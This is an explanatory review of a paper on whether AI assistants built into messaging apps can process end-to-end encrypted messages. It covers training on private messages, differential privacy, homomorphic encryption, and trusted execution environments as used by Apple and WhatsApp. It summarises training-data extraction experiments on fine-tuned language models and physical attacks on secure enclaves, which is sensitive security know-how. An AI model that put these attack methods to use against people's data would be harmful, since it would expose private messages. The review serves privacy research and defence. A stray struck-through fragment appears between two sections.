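# "How to Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI" by Mallory Knodel and co-authors

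## The paper's question and what end-to-end encryption promises

End-to-end encryption (E2EE) allows only the sender and intended recipients to read a message, not the company that carries it. iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal use it by default, and billions of people rely on it. In the last few years, makers of phones and messaging apps have begun to add AI assistants that summarize conversations, draft text and answer questions inside a chat. An assistant has to read a message to summarize it, and most large AI models run on company servers, because phones lack the computing power.

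In *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI models built into an app can process end-to-end encrypted (E2EE) messages without breaking E2EE and, if so, to what extent and under what conditions. They answered with four recommendations. Companies should not train shared models (models that other people can query) on E2EE messages. They should process such messages on the user's own device where possible, and elsewhere only if no outsider can see or use the content. They should not advertise E2EE without qualification if outsiders use message content by default. AI features should generally stay off until the user turns them on.

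Eight of the nine authors were at New York University, and Andrés Fábrega was at Cornell. Mallory Knodel, who had led work on a draft definition of end-to-end encryption for the Internet Engineering Task Force, had the initial idea. Knodel developed the structure and recommendations with Sunoo Park, a computer scientist and lawyer who was the faculty lead. Fábrega, Betty Li Hou and Derek Yen wrote the technical parts, and Daniella Ferrari and Jacob Leiken wrote the legal parts. Sam de Alfaro led the case studies, and Kyunghyun Cho advised.

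The December 2024 version examined one product, Apple Intelligence. The March 2025 revision added Samsung's Galaxy AI and Meta AI in WhatsApp. The team worked from the companies' public documentation and did not test the products. It applied its recommendations in detail only to Apple Intelligence.

Also in March 2025, the paper was on the program of Real World Crypto in Sofia, a conference of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). IACR's *Accepted Papers* (2025) lists it with all nine authors. This was not formal publication, because the conference selects talks and does not publish peer-reviewed papers, as Bonneau notes in *Best of Real World Crypto 2025* (2025). The paper appears to remain a preprint, since a February 2026 copy of Park's homepage still lists it under "Manuscripts", separate from the publications.

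Three trends worried the authors. First, AI assistants used to be separate programs that people chose to open, but companies now build them into other apps and often turn them on by default. Second, developers are running short of human-written text to train on. They have used what is public and are turning to data they hold privately, and some have quietly rewritten their terms of service to allow this. The large platforms still kept E2EE messages out of training when the paper appeared. Third, the authors think business incentives have shifted. In 2016, privacy was good business, and Apple and Facebook won praise for refusing to weaken their encryption for governments. Now companies are under pressure to release AI features and find data for them. This last claim is the most speculative, because it is partly an interpretation of companies' motives and the authors themselves cite research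 in which consumers were wary of AI products.

### One message from Alice to Bob

When Alice sends Bob a message, it passes through the platform's servers, even though it seems to go straight to him. Without end-to-end encryption, the platform could read it there.

With E2EE, Alice's phone turns the readable text (plaintext) into scrambled data (ciphertext) and sends only the ciphertext to the platform, which passes it on to Bob's phone. Bob's phone turns it back into plaintext using a secret key that was created on the phone and never shared with the platform. A hacker who breaks into the platform's servers, a curious employee, or a government that orders the company to hand over what it has would get only ciphertext.

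This works only if the mathematical problem behind the encryption is too hard for computers to solve in practice, the app's code is correct, the phones are free of malware, and Alice and Bob keep their keys secret. The platform usually writes the app, so users have to trust the platform's code. The app that decrypts Bob's messages could also send copies elsewhere, and most users would never notice.

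### What an outsider may not learn

Under the technical standard that Knodel and colleagues call E2EE confidentiality, a third party who knows a message's length can do no better than guess at anything else that could be computed from its content, such as its first letter, its language, or whether it contains the word "doctor". This is stricter than the promise people tend to hear, which is that nobody else can read their messages.

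Cryptographers can write this down precisely. Let *m* be the message, |*m*| its length, *c* the ciphertext and *f* any function of the message. For every observer *A* with realistic computing power there is a guesser *B*, who never sees the ciphertext, such that

Pr[*A*(*c*, |*m*|) = *f*(*m*)] ≤ Pr[*B*(|*m*|) = *f*(*m*)] + ε

where ε is too small to matter. "Guessing" here includes guessing well. Suppose that one in fifty messages of a certain length contains "doctor". Somebody who always answers "no" will be right 98% of the time, with or without encryption. The standard requires that having the ciphertext should not noticeably improve on that.

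Even a single yes-or-no answer about a message is worth protecting, because sometimes one word is the secret. An employer who learns that a message contains "union" may not need to read the rest. Anyone who could test for one word could also test for a thousand, or ask for the letters one at a time, and would eventually have the whole message.

Knodel and colleagues use "derivative" for any information that depends on a message's content, and they give derivatives the same protection as the message. Derivatives include a summary, a label such as "urgent" and, on their account, an AI model whose training data included the message.

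The standard covers only content. E2EE does not promise to hide metadata, such as who writes to whom, when and how often. The authors discuss a 2021 Indian measure that required platforms to be able to trace which user first shared a piece of content. They judge that this does not violate E2EE confidentiality, because the first sender's identity is not content. That seems right about the requirement in the abstract, but much depends on how a platform meets it. A platform that did so by collecting a fingerprint computed from the text of every message would be collecting derivatives of content.

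### Third parties and assistants

An endpoint is a user and the devices on which they have set up the app. A third party is anyone other than a message's sender and intended recipients. The platform is therefore a third party to Alice's message, even though it wrote the app she is using, and so is any contractor it hires. But if Alice asks a cloud assistant about the weather, the company that runs the assistant is not a third party, because she addressed the question to it.

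The authors also define "E2EE content" as any data that a provider states or implies is under E2EE, along with all derivatives of that data. If a company calls its messaging app end-to-end encrypted and says no more, the authors take the claim to cover every text, picture and voice message that users exchange. The paper is partly about consumer law, and this definition keeps a company from narrowing its obligations by being vague, though it is a little odd to let advertising set the scope of a security term.

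AI models can use this content in training or inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (billions or more) that determine its output, by running large amounts of data through it. In inference, the trained model answers a request. The two often overlap, since companies store requests and train later versions on them. A conversation that Bob submits for a summary could therefore shape a model that strangers query.

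Only some assistants in messaging apps receive E2EE content. When the authors looked at WhatsApp in early 2025, a user could reach Meta AI, the assistant of WhatsApp's parent company, through the search bar, in a one-to-one chat with the assistant, or by typing "@Meta AI" in a conversation with other people. The search bar and the one-to-one chat are standalone tools, which receive only what the user addresses to them. In a group chat, the assistant is integrated into an E2EE conversation, and messages that mention it, along with explicit replies to those messages, go to Meta. The paper is about integrated assistants and covers standalone ones only where the provider gives the impression that they are E2EE too.

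### Protection from ordinary use

Some of the protection people get from E2EE comes from its wide use rather than its mathematics. If only dissidents and journalists used encrypted apps, having one on your phone would be grounds for suspicion. Because billions of people use the same apps for everyday messages, an observer learns very little from seeing one on your phone. Knodel and colleagues call this a systemic protection, or a network effect. A special app for top-secret messages could not provide it, however good the encryption. The protection also varies by place, since wide use in one country may do nothing for a user in another.

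Convenience therefore has some security value. An app that gives up every convenient feature to make confidentiality stricter may lose so many users that those who remain stand out. The authors accept this, but they do not think it justifies adding whatever features users might like.

They are more worried about the opposite mistake. The systemic protection depends on people being able to assume that an app described as E2EE keeps everyone else out. They write that "perhaps the greatest risk" is that E2EE becomes a bonus feature that companies routinely compromise for convenience. Knodel and colleagues give the same warning, without the "perhaps", in the abstract of a talk on the same work.

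### From "Strict E2EE" to "No E2EE"

Messaging apps do more than deliver messages, and some of their extra features expose message content. To show a link preview, for example, an app needs a third party to process the link. Because the link is part of the message, this violates the strict standard.

Knodel and colleagues introduce the term "caveat feature" for a common convenience that exposes a strictly limited type or amount of content in an app that otherwise offers the strongest protection available. They do not conclude that Signal isn't really end-to-end encrypted. They then sort apps into five categories.

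| Category | What puts an app there | The authors' examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict E2EE | No third party sees or uses any E2EE content, whatever the settings | No major app |
| 2. E2EE in current practice | The only exceptions are caveat features, and each user can switch all of them off | Signal, WhatsApp |
| 3. E2EE with opt out | Strong E2EE is available, but it is off by default or users can turn it off | Zoom |
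| 4. E2EE options available | E2EE covers limited features, and no setting extends it to all the main content | Telegram |
| 5. No E2EE | Everything else, including apps that encrypt data but not end to end | None named |

When companies or cryptographers call an app end-to-end encrypted, they generally mean "Strict E2EE" or "E2EE in current practice". Zoom fits neither category because its users have to turn E2EE on, although they can make it the default for their own accounts. On Telegram, E2EE is always off by default, and users have to turn it on for each chat. Apps like these also lack the systemic protection, because turning E2EE on sets a person apart from most users.

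WhatsApp's placement is harder to defend. The paper cites its backups, which can store chats without E2EE, as one reason it falls short of "Strict E2EE". But a backup can contain a user's entire message history, and the authors say in a footnote that they would not count third-party processing of a majority of E2EE content as "strictly limited". They admit that the phrase is ambiguous and, instead of setting a threshold, accept the caveat features already common in the most prominent apps. This makes the category more a description of current practice than a standard. The option to switch features off also leaves a gap, because Alice's messages may still be in Bob's backups after she disables her own.

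The authors do not make this allowance for integrated AI assistants. An assistant may process a large share of a conversation, so it is not a caveat feature, and adding an assistant can move an app down the list.

### Pasting messages into ChatGPT

Bob can copy Alice's message into ChatGPT, and Knodel and colleagues agree that this does not violate E2EE confidentiality. Why should it matter if Bob's app does the copying for him?

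The definition of confidentiality does not settle this, because in both cases the message crossed the platform's servers as ciphertext, and the plaintext later left a phone that was entitled to have it. The authors point out that no technical measure could let Bob read a message and also prevent him from showing it to someone. They compare it to a coded letter, which a friend can always decode and pass around. The comparison is imperfect because the friend has to decide to show the letter, while a company can set up a phone to send out plaintext automatically.

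Their reply to the objection is that a company offering an E2EE app has promised to stay out of its users' messages and to design its systems accordingly. If Bob pastes Alice's message into a chatbot, he may be betraying her trust, but the company has kept its promise. Pasting is also one person's deliberate act, whereas a built-in feature makes the same disclosure routine for everyone who uses it, with encouragement from the company that promised confidentiality.

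I̶t̶ ̶

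## Training AI models on encrypted messages

Recommendation 1 is the only one of the four without conditions. Knodel and colleagues hold that training a shared model on E2EE content is incompatible with E2EE, however the company goes about it. They call a model shared, for a given conversation, if anyone other than the senders and recipients may be able to query it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

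1. A trained model depends on its training data, because training computes the model's parameters from that data.
2. E2EE forbids third parties any information that depends on a message's content.
3. People who query a shared model receive answers computed from its parameters, and so from other people's messages.
4. Training a shared model on E2EE messages therefore gives third parties something that E2EE forbids them.

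"How to Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI" suggests thinking of a model as a bundle of its training data, stored imperfectly in its parameters. On this view, a company that holds a model trained on private messages also holds those messages in imperfect form. Encrypting the model would keep the company from accessing them, but users could still ask the model questions and get answers computed from them.

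This argument rests on the definition of E2EE, so it holds even if no message ever leaks. If a company trained its assistant on everyone's chats, and attackers tried for ten years to extract a single sentence and failed, the training would still have violated E2EE, because people outside those conversations would have been receiving derivatives of them the whole time.

The ban on derivatives is the premise most open to challenge. The formal standard requires that an outsider's guesses about a message not noticeably improve. A model trained on billions of messages might depend on Alice's "See you at six" so faintly that no query would help anyone guess it. "How to Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI" covers this case by counting even the faintest dependence as a derivative. Someone who accepts the guessing standard but not that broad definition could argue that training on some messages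 is harmless. But a company can't easily know in advance which messages those are, and models sometimes retain far more than a faint trace.

### Getting the training data back out

Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, even in ordinary use. Researchers call this memorization and do not fully understand it. An attacker can also test whether a particular text was in the training set (a membership inference attack) or recover the text itself (an extraction attack).

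Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether contact details could be extracted from models trained on them. They mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with the text that came before it, into 75,000 other training examples. Each address or number appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They used the mixture to fine-tune, or further train, four small language models. They then prompted each model with the text before an address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

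Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, produced 46.9% of the values it had seen 5 times and 88.1% of those it had seen 10 times. Llama-3.2-1B produced 16.4% and 64.4%, respectively. Gemma-3-1B produced almost none of the values it had seen 10 times or fewer, but 61.7% of those it had seen 50 times.

Some of this could be guesswork, since a model might work out an email address from a sentence that names its owner. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that reproducing training text is evidence of memorization only if the model does worse on comparable text it never saw. A second experiment by Noor and colleagues largely addresses this concern. They trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 values, varying how often each was repeated, and extracted none of them at one repetition, 36% at five and 90% at ten. If the model had been guessing from context, it should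 have done just as well at one repetition as at ten.

People repeat themselves in chats too, and a home address or door code may come up dozens of times. But the results may not apply directly, because the models were tiny by commercial standards and one of their training tasks was to pick out personal information, which may have made extraction easier.

Removing duplicates before training would not reliably prevent memorization. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on German hospital discharge summaries and tried to extract people's names. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. They suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the model's task matter more.

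### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one entry in a dataset can affect the result of a computation. In AI training, engineers usually achieve it by capping the influence of each example and adding random noise. The guarantee is

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

where *M* is the training procedure, *D* and *D*′ are datasets that differ in one entry, and *S* is any set of models that the training might produce. The company chooses ε, which here is a privacy setting and not the negligible error in the definition of E2EE confidentiality.

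Suppose that *D* contains Alice's message about her doctor and *D*′ does not. Without the message, there is a 10% chance that training produces a model that completes "Alice is seeing a" with "doctor". If ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so including the message can raise that chance to at most about 27%. If ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11 and the limit is about 11%. The smaller ε protects Alice much better, but an outsider can still learn something from the model about what she wrote.

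The factor is exactly 1 only when ε = 0, in which case Alice's message makes no difference to the odds of any outcome. The same guarantee covers every message, so the company could remove them all, one at a time, without changing those odds. The odds are therefore the same as if it had trained on no messages, which means the model has learned nothing from them. Knodel and colleagues likewise write that a company can reach ε = 0 only by leaving the private data out.

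Encryption allows a minuscule error, but setting ε to a minuscule value instead of zero doesn't help. With ε = 2^−80, a trillion messages together could change the probability of any outcome by less than one part in a trillion.

Looser settings protect too little, because the effects of repeated messages add up. If ten of Alice's messages mention her diagnosis and ε = 1 for each message, the combined factor is e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to give her meaningful protection. A company could instead treat everything one user writes as a single entry. That would cover Alice's own messages, but not what Bob and her sister write about her.

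### Sanitization, federated learning and multi-party computation

Data sanitization means removing sensitive information before training. Software can find most phone numbers, but no general rule would pick out a message like "same place as last time", which might be the most sensitive one in a conversation. Encryption avoids this problem by hiding everything. Sanitization could match that protection only by treating every word as sensitive, which would leave nothing to train on.

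In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. The messages never leave the phone, but the changes depend on them, and so does the combined model that everybody then queries.

Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data, but it doesn't limit what the result reveals. A group of employees could use it to learn their average salary and nothing else. They could also use it to compute a list of all their salaries, in which case it would hide nothing. A model trained on messages this way depends on them just as much as one trained in the usual way.

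This explains an apparent disagreement between the paper and *AI Assistants*, a summary by six of its authors (De Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues). The summary lists multi-party computation among the techniques that offer the same level of confidentiality as E2EE. That is true of the computation itself, but the objection to shared models concerns the computation's output.

A company could also combine methods, using multi-party computation to hide the messages during training and differential privacy to limit what the finished model reveals. This is the best case for training on private messages, but it still fails Recommendation 1 because each message would have a small effect on the model.

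### Is an all-or-nothing standard too strict?

A reasonable objection is that this dismisses protection that works. When Noor and colleagues repeated their experiment using differential privacy with ε = 5, they extracted none of the values in 9,600 attempts, even at 50 repetitions. The theoretical guarantee at that setting is weak, since e^5 is about 148. *TRAP* (2026) reports a different defense that reduces worst-case leakage with little loss of usefulness, in models of up to eight billion parameters.

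The paper accepts some features with caveats, such as link previews, and this strengthens the objection. A link preview discloses a whole link to a third party, while a model trained with a small ε might reveal less than that about any message, so Knodel and colleagues can't argue that link previews always leak less. But they can still reply that a preview involves a small part of a conversation and users can switch it off, whereas training might draw on all of it and a company can't practically remove a message from a trained model.

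"How to Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI" calls these techniques valuable, so the objection, which works against anyone who thinks they are worthless, does not apply to it. The paper argues that they offer a different kind of protection, one that comes in degrees, while E2EE is a yes-or-no promise. A company could train on messages with differential privacy and defend that choice on its merits, but it could not also say that nobody outside the conversation gets anything derived from the messages.

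There is also a practical case for the strict rule. Differential privacy made the models in the experiment considerably less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma-2-2B fell from 86.5% to 73.8% and Llama-3.2-1B from 78.8% to 47.4%. Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy cut one measure of leakage by over 60%, more than any other method they tried, but that training was unstable and results varied widely between runs. Companies would therefore be tempted to loosen the privacy setting, and hardly any users could tell whether a given ε was safe. The promise "We do not train on your messages" is much easier to understand and to hold a company to.

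### Models that only one user can query

Knodel and colleagues allow some training on E2EE messages. A user's phone may train a model on the messages the user has sent and received, as long as the model stays on the phone. The user was entitled to read those messages, and no third party receives anything. The phone can use the full text, without adding noise or deleting anything.

Knodel and co-authors also allow per-user models on a server, where each model learns from only one user and only that user can query it. The company must keep users' data strictly apart and protect the processing itself, which is the harder problem. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each user would be expensive for an app with many users. A cheaper design uses one shared model that never trains on messages. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves relevant messages from that user's data, uses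 them for that answer, and then returns the model to its previous state.

Isolation doesn't resolve every case. Suppose Bob's model drafts a reply to Carol that includes something Alice told him in confidence, and Bob sends it. Carol now has a derivative of Alice's message. Because Bob chose to send the reply, this resembles pasting a message into a chatbot, except that he may not realize where the sentence came from. A model for a group chat raises a similar problem. Letting all members query it seems harmless if they all received every message, but someone who joins later could query a model trained on messages sent before they arrived.

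Appendix A of the paper is stricter than the main text. It calls training on personal data "fundamentally incompatible with E2EE" and says that no implementation of training on messages can guarantee confidentiality. Read literally, this would rule out the on-device training that the main text calls fully compatible. The main text is the better guide because it follows from the paper's definitions. If a model never leaves a user's phone, no third party receives anything.

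### What companies say about training

In their statements, the companies generally distinguish private messages from prompts to an assistant. Apple's documentation, as Knodel and colleagues read it in early 2025, said that the company did not train its models on users' private personal data or interactions. Siri could also pass requests to ChatGPT if the user had enabled this. OpenAI could not train on requests from users who were not logged in to ChatGPT. For logged-in users, the account's settings applied, and these allowed training by default. Knodel and colleagues conclude that this part of Apple's system violates Recommendation 1.

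Samsung's documentation in January 2025 said that cloud models could train on users' queries. The company contradicted this at a launch event the same month, saying that cloud queries from its new Galaxy S25 phones would not be used for training and that it would delete the data after responding.

In a July 2024 copy of a post about its AI features, Meta said without exception that it did not train on the content of private messages with friends and family. The current version of that post, Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023), adds "unless you or someone in the chat chooses to share those messages" with its AIs. The same exception appears in Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), where Meta describes the change as a clarification in a note dated March 27, 2026. It may well be a clarification, since Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) had already quoted Meta as saying that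 it could train on messages to its AI chats. Knodel and colleagues found no way for WhatsApp users to opt out of this training.

Bob's own question to Meta AI is not E2EE content. But if he also shares a message Alice sent under E2EE, the phrase "someone in the chat" in Meta's policy leaves room to train a shared model on her message, even though she did not choose to share it. Recommendation 1 has no exception for this case.

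The exception does not give Meta AI access to all of a user's WhatsApp messages, and the Spanish fact-checking site Maldita.es (2026) rejected a rumor that it could read them all. WhatsApp has also added AI features meant to prevent the company from seeing messages at all. WhatsApp says neither it nor Meta can read the messages its summary tool processes, and Stuff (2026) reports that a new "Incognito Chat" with Meta AI does not save conversations by default. If Meta cannot read or keep a message, it cannot train on it, but this protection depends on how well its servers block the company's access.

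## Processing encrypted messages on phones and on servers

A company can keep messages out of training and still expose them when its assistant answers a request. In Recommendation 2, Knodel and colleagues address this by holding that an AI feature may be compatible with E2EE only if developers process messages on the user's own device wherever possible. When developers have to process messages elsewhere, third parties must be unable to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and the company may use it only to fulfill that user's requests.

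The most important part of the condition is "without breaking encryption". A company would not meet it by promising not to look at the messages, locking its employees out of the servers or running the model inside special hardware, because somebody could still get at the messages by breaking the promise or by getting past the lock or the hardware.

### One request, four questions

Suppose Bob finds 300 unread messages from Alice and Carol in a group chat and taps "Summarize". The paper's test starts with where the model runs. If it runs on Bob's phone, the feature is fully compatible with E2EE and the test ends there, because nobody else receives anything. But phones can run only small models.

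If the model runs on a server and nothing shields the processing, the company could read all 300 messages. This design fails even if the company deletes them a second later.

If a server protects messages while processing them, encryption can pass the test because it offers the same kind of security as E2EE. Hardware protection can't pass, though Knodel and colleagues call it a substantial improvement on an unprotected server.

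The last question is whether the model is shared, which matters only if it has been trained on E2EE messages. A design that shares such a model violates Recommendation 1, however well it protects Bob's request.

| Where the model runs | What keeps the company out | Compatible with E2EE? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's phone | The messages never leave the phone | Yes |
| Ordinary server | The company's word | No |
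| Server using fully homomorphic encryption | Encryption | Yes, unless the model is shared and trained on E2EE messages |
| Server using a trusted execution environment | Hardware | No, but much safer than an ordinary server |

The company must also use the messages only to produce the summary. Counting how many summaries mentioned a pregnancy would break this condition, even if no employee read the summaries.

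Adding an assistant that fails the test moves an app down the paper's five categories. An app in the top two categories drops to "E2EE with opt out" if the assistant is off by default or users can switch it off throughout the app. It drops to "E2EE options available" if the assistant is on by default and users can switch it off only in particular chats, and to "No E2EE" if they can't switch it off at all.

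### Fully homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Bob's phone would encrypt the chat and send the ciphertext. The server would run the model on the ciphertext and return an encrypted summary, which only Bob's phone could decrypt.

This is possible because the server can combine ciphertexts in ways that match arithmetic on the hidden numbers. If Enc encrypts a number and Dec decrypts it, then

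Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊕ Enc(*b*)) = *a* + *b*

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊗ Enc(*b*)) = *a* × *b*

where ⊕ and ⊗ are operations that anyone can perform on ciphertexts without the secret key. Running a language model mostly means adding and multiplying numbers, and a server can approximate the remaining steps the same way. In principle it could therefore write Bob's summary without learning a word of the chat.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is expensive because each ciphertext is far larger than the number it hides, and every operation adds a little noise, which would corrupt the answer if the server didn't keep clearing it. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate by Zama, a company that develops FHE, of about $5,000 per word for an average-sized language model. At that price, a 200-word summary would cost $1 million.

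That figure is historical and a poor guide to prices in late 2026, but even if costs fell ten-thousandfold, Bob's summary would still cost $100. Apple and Meta chose hardware instead for their own assistants.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor meant to hide data and computation even from the machine's owner. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, explains that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. For example, a cloud provider can own the server while the chip's maker supplies the protection.

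To summarize Bob's chat this way, the company loads the model and its surrounding code into the TEE. The hardware keeps the rest of the server, including the operating system, from reading or changing the program's memory while it runs. The TEE also holds a secret key, and Bob's phone encrypts the chat so that only this key can decrypt it. The program decrypts the chat inside the TEE, summarizes it, encrypts the summary and sends it back.

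Bob's phone uses remote attestation to tell a real TEE from an ordinary server labeled as one. The chip signs a certificate containing a fingerprint of the code it has loaded, and the phone checks the fingerprint before sending anything. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how outside auditors can compare these fingerprints with published source code and use public logs to check later what ran on a given day. A valid certificate identifies the code but doesn't guarantee that the code is free of mistakes.

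Knodel and colleagues argue that encryption and TEEs are secure under different conditions. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are hard to solve and on correct software. A TEE depends on a sound chip design and on nobody tampering with the chip while making, assembling or installing it. They call the two kinds of security incomparable and conclude that a company can't replace encryption with a TEE and still call the result E2EE.

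For Bob's summary, "incomparable" understates the risk of using the TEE. Alice's messages still reach Bob's phone under encryption, and his phone encrypts them again for the server. Sending the chat to the server adds a risk without removing any, because an attacker can still get the messages by breaking the encryption and can now also get them by breaking the TEE.

E2EE also depends on hardware, because Alice's and Bob's phones hold the messages in readable form. But Alice and Bob keep their own phones, whereas the server is in a building owned by the company that encryption is supposed to prevent from reading the messages.

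*How to Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* also points out that widely used encryption has withstood decades of scrutiny, while researchers keep finding flaws in TEEs. Recent news complicates the claim about encryption. In December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Anthropic separately published a theoretical quantum attack on two newer encryption standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

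This does little to strengthen the case for TEEs, because they also use cryptography to receive messages and sign certificates. Weak algorithms are also easier to replace than chips. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) write in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* that better algorithms already exist, and they advise users to keep their software up to date. But an update can't protect ciphertext that somebody has already collected.

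### What attackers have managed

Since 2025, researchers have published several physical attacks on the TEEs used in servers. They placed a device on the connection between the processor and its memory and obtained data that was supposed to stay hidden. WireTap and Battering RAM targeted Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV, two widely used designs, and TEE.fail extended the approach to machines with newer DDR5 memory. In some cases the researchers recovered the keys that chips use to sign attestation certificates. Anyone with such a key could pass off an unprotected computer as a TEE, and phones would send it their users' messages.

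All of these attacks required physical access to a machine. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a defense of the technology on the forum of the blockchain organization Flashbots, puts "attacks" in quotation marks because the chip makers never claimed to protect against physical access. That is a fair defense of the chip makers, but it is less comforting for Bob, because a company that processes his messages in its own data center has physical access to every machine there.

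Attackers don't always need physical access to the hardware. Earlier attacks exploited features such as the small caches of fast memory that programs on the same chip share. Knodel and colleagues note that known techniques can't fully prevent some of these attacks. Ordinary mistakes in the code inside a TEE can also leak data.

In late 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used the secrets. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three providers. Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which runs all its models in TEEs. This single case doesn't prove that anybody broke a chip. But TEE providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so it is not a good sign that one seems to have been among the three disconnected.

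### Apple Intelligence

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in October 2024. Knodel and colleagues found that it could handle a request in three ways. A model with about three billion parameters handles simpler requests on the device. Harder requests go to a larger model in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of TEEs. Requests can also go to ChatGPT if the user has enabled it.

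| Recommendation | On-device model | Private Cloud Compute | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | Meets it | Meets it | Violates it for logged-in users who keep the default settings |
| 2. Processing | Meets it | Violates it, because the shield is hardware | Violates it, because OpenAI receives the content |
| 3. Disclosure | Apple may call it E2EE | Apple must explain the limits of TEEs | Apple must say that OpenAI receives the content and how it may use it |
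| 4. Opt-in consent | Violates it since iOS 18.3 | Violates it since iOS 18.3 | Meets it |

Private Cloud Compute fails Recommendation 2 despite careful engineering. Apple said it deleted users' data as soon as it had returned an answer, published every production version of the software in a log that nobody could alter undetected, and X-rayed hardware during assembly to look for tampering. These measures make an attack harder, but the guarantee still depends on hardware rather than cryptography. By the same reasoning, no improvement to the chips could make the system meet the recommendation.

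Apple Intelligence was off by default when it launched with iOS 18.1. Apple switched it on by default with iOS 18.3, in early 2025, so the first two routes no longer meet Recommendation 4, which covers consent. ChatGPT, the least private of the three, is the only one that meets it.

Software on the device decides where each request is processed, and Apple's documentation did not explain how. Users had to approve requests to ChatGPT unless they had turned the prompts off, but it was unclear whether they could tell when a request went to Private Cloud Compute instead of the on-device model. Only on-device processing keeps messages under E2EE. If Bob tapped "Summarize" twice in one day, Alice's messages might stay on his phone the first time and go to Private Cloud Compute the second.

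Apple has since given Siri more ways to reach messages. In early 2025, Siri could draw content from an app only if the developer had integrated Siri and the user had not turned the integration off. By November 2026, Siri could also use what is on the screen through a feature called Onscreen Awareness, which Signal had begun to block, as Cluley (2026) reports in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*.

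### WhatsApp's Private Processing and Incognito Chat

In April 2025, Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp called Private Processing. Meta first used it to summarize messages and help users write them. In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses Private Processing for whole conversations with Meta AI. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes the design using Meta's technical white paper and other public documents.

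A request first goes through a relay run by Fastly, an outside company, which can identify the sender but can't read the request. Meta's gateway then receives the encrypted request without the sender's identity, which makes it harder for someone inside Meta to single out one person's messages. Before sending any content, the phone checks an attestation certificate against the code that Meta has logged publicly. It then encrypts the content with a temporary key that it shares only with the TEE, which runs on AMD and Nvidia chips. The TEE decrypts the request, runs the model, encrypts the answer and clears the data from its memory.

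Two security firms examined the system. Before launch, Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them severe, and Meta fixed the severe ones. One would have let the software that manages the server supply false information about the machine's hardware and so read protected memory. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input left out of the attestation fingerprint can become a vulnerability, since an attacker could change it and the certificate would look the same.

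NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing the summary tool. It confirmed from the source code that the tool keeps no data between requests, but noted that users stay anonymous only if Meta and the relay don't work together.

The audits are good evidence that Meta built what it described, but weaker evidence that the system is safe, because one review found eight severe flaws and may have missed others. Christakis and Swire, who are generally favorable, say the audits don't show that the system is unbreakable.

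WhatsApp's summary tool fares the same as Private Cloud Compute because its model also runs on a server and relies on hardware to protect messages. Since the system keeps nothing to train on, it meets Recommendation 1 and the rule that a company use content only for the user's request, but it fails the rule about breaking encryption. The paper places WhatsApp in the second category, "E2EE in current practice", which can apply only to the app without such features. With them, WhatsApp belongs in the third category at best.

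Incognito Chat is an easier case because it is a standalone tool. If Bob asks it about a rash, it doesn't process any message from Alice, and the strict test applies only if Meta gives the impression that the chat is E2EE. Side Chat, which Meta had announced but not released as of May 2026, would use the context of an existing conversation to help one member privately. It would process other people's messages, so the full test would apply.

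Web search is another gap in the TEE's protection, because search terms derived from the conversation have to leave the TEE. Meta AI can search the web during an Incognito Chat, though Meta says it does not link the search to the user's identity, and users can turn search off. If Side Chat could search too, a question about Alice's diagnosis might send part of her message to a search engine.

### Are TEEs good enough?

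The case for TEEs starts from the fact that most chatbot companies store conversations for training and analysis. For this reason, Moxie Marlinspike, who built Signal, compares using a chatbot to joining a huge group chat. Marlinspike now runs Confer, a chatbot that also relies on TEEs, and says that only users can read their chats there, according to Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* adds that people who don't feel safe asking an assistant about a worrying symptom may not ask at all, and that a company's promise is not enough to reassure them. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing a private service of this kind.

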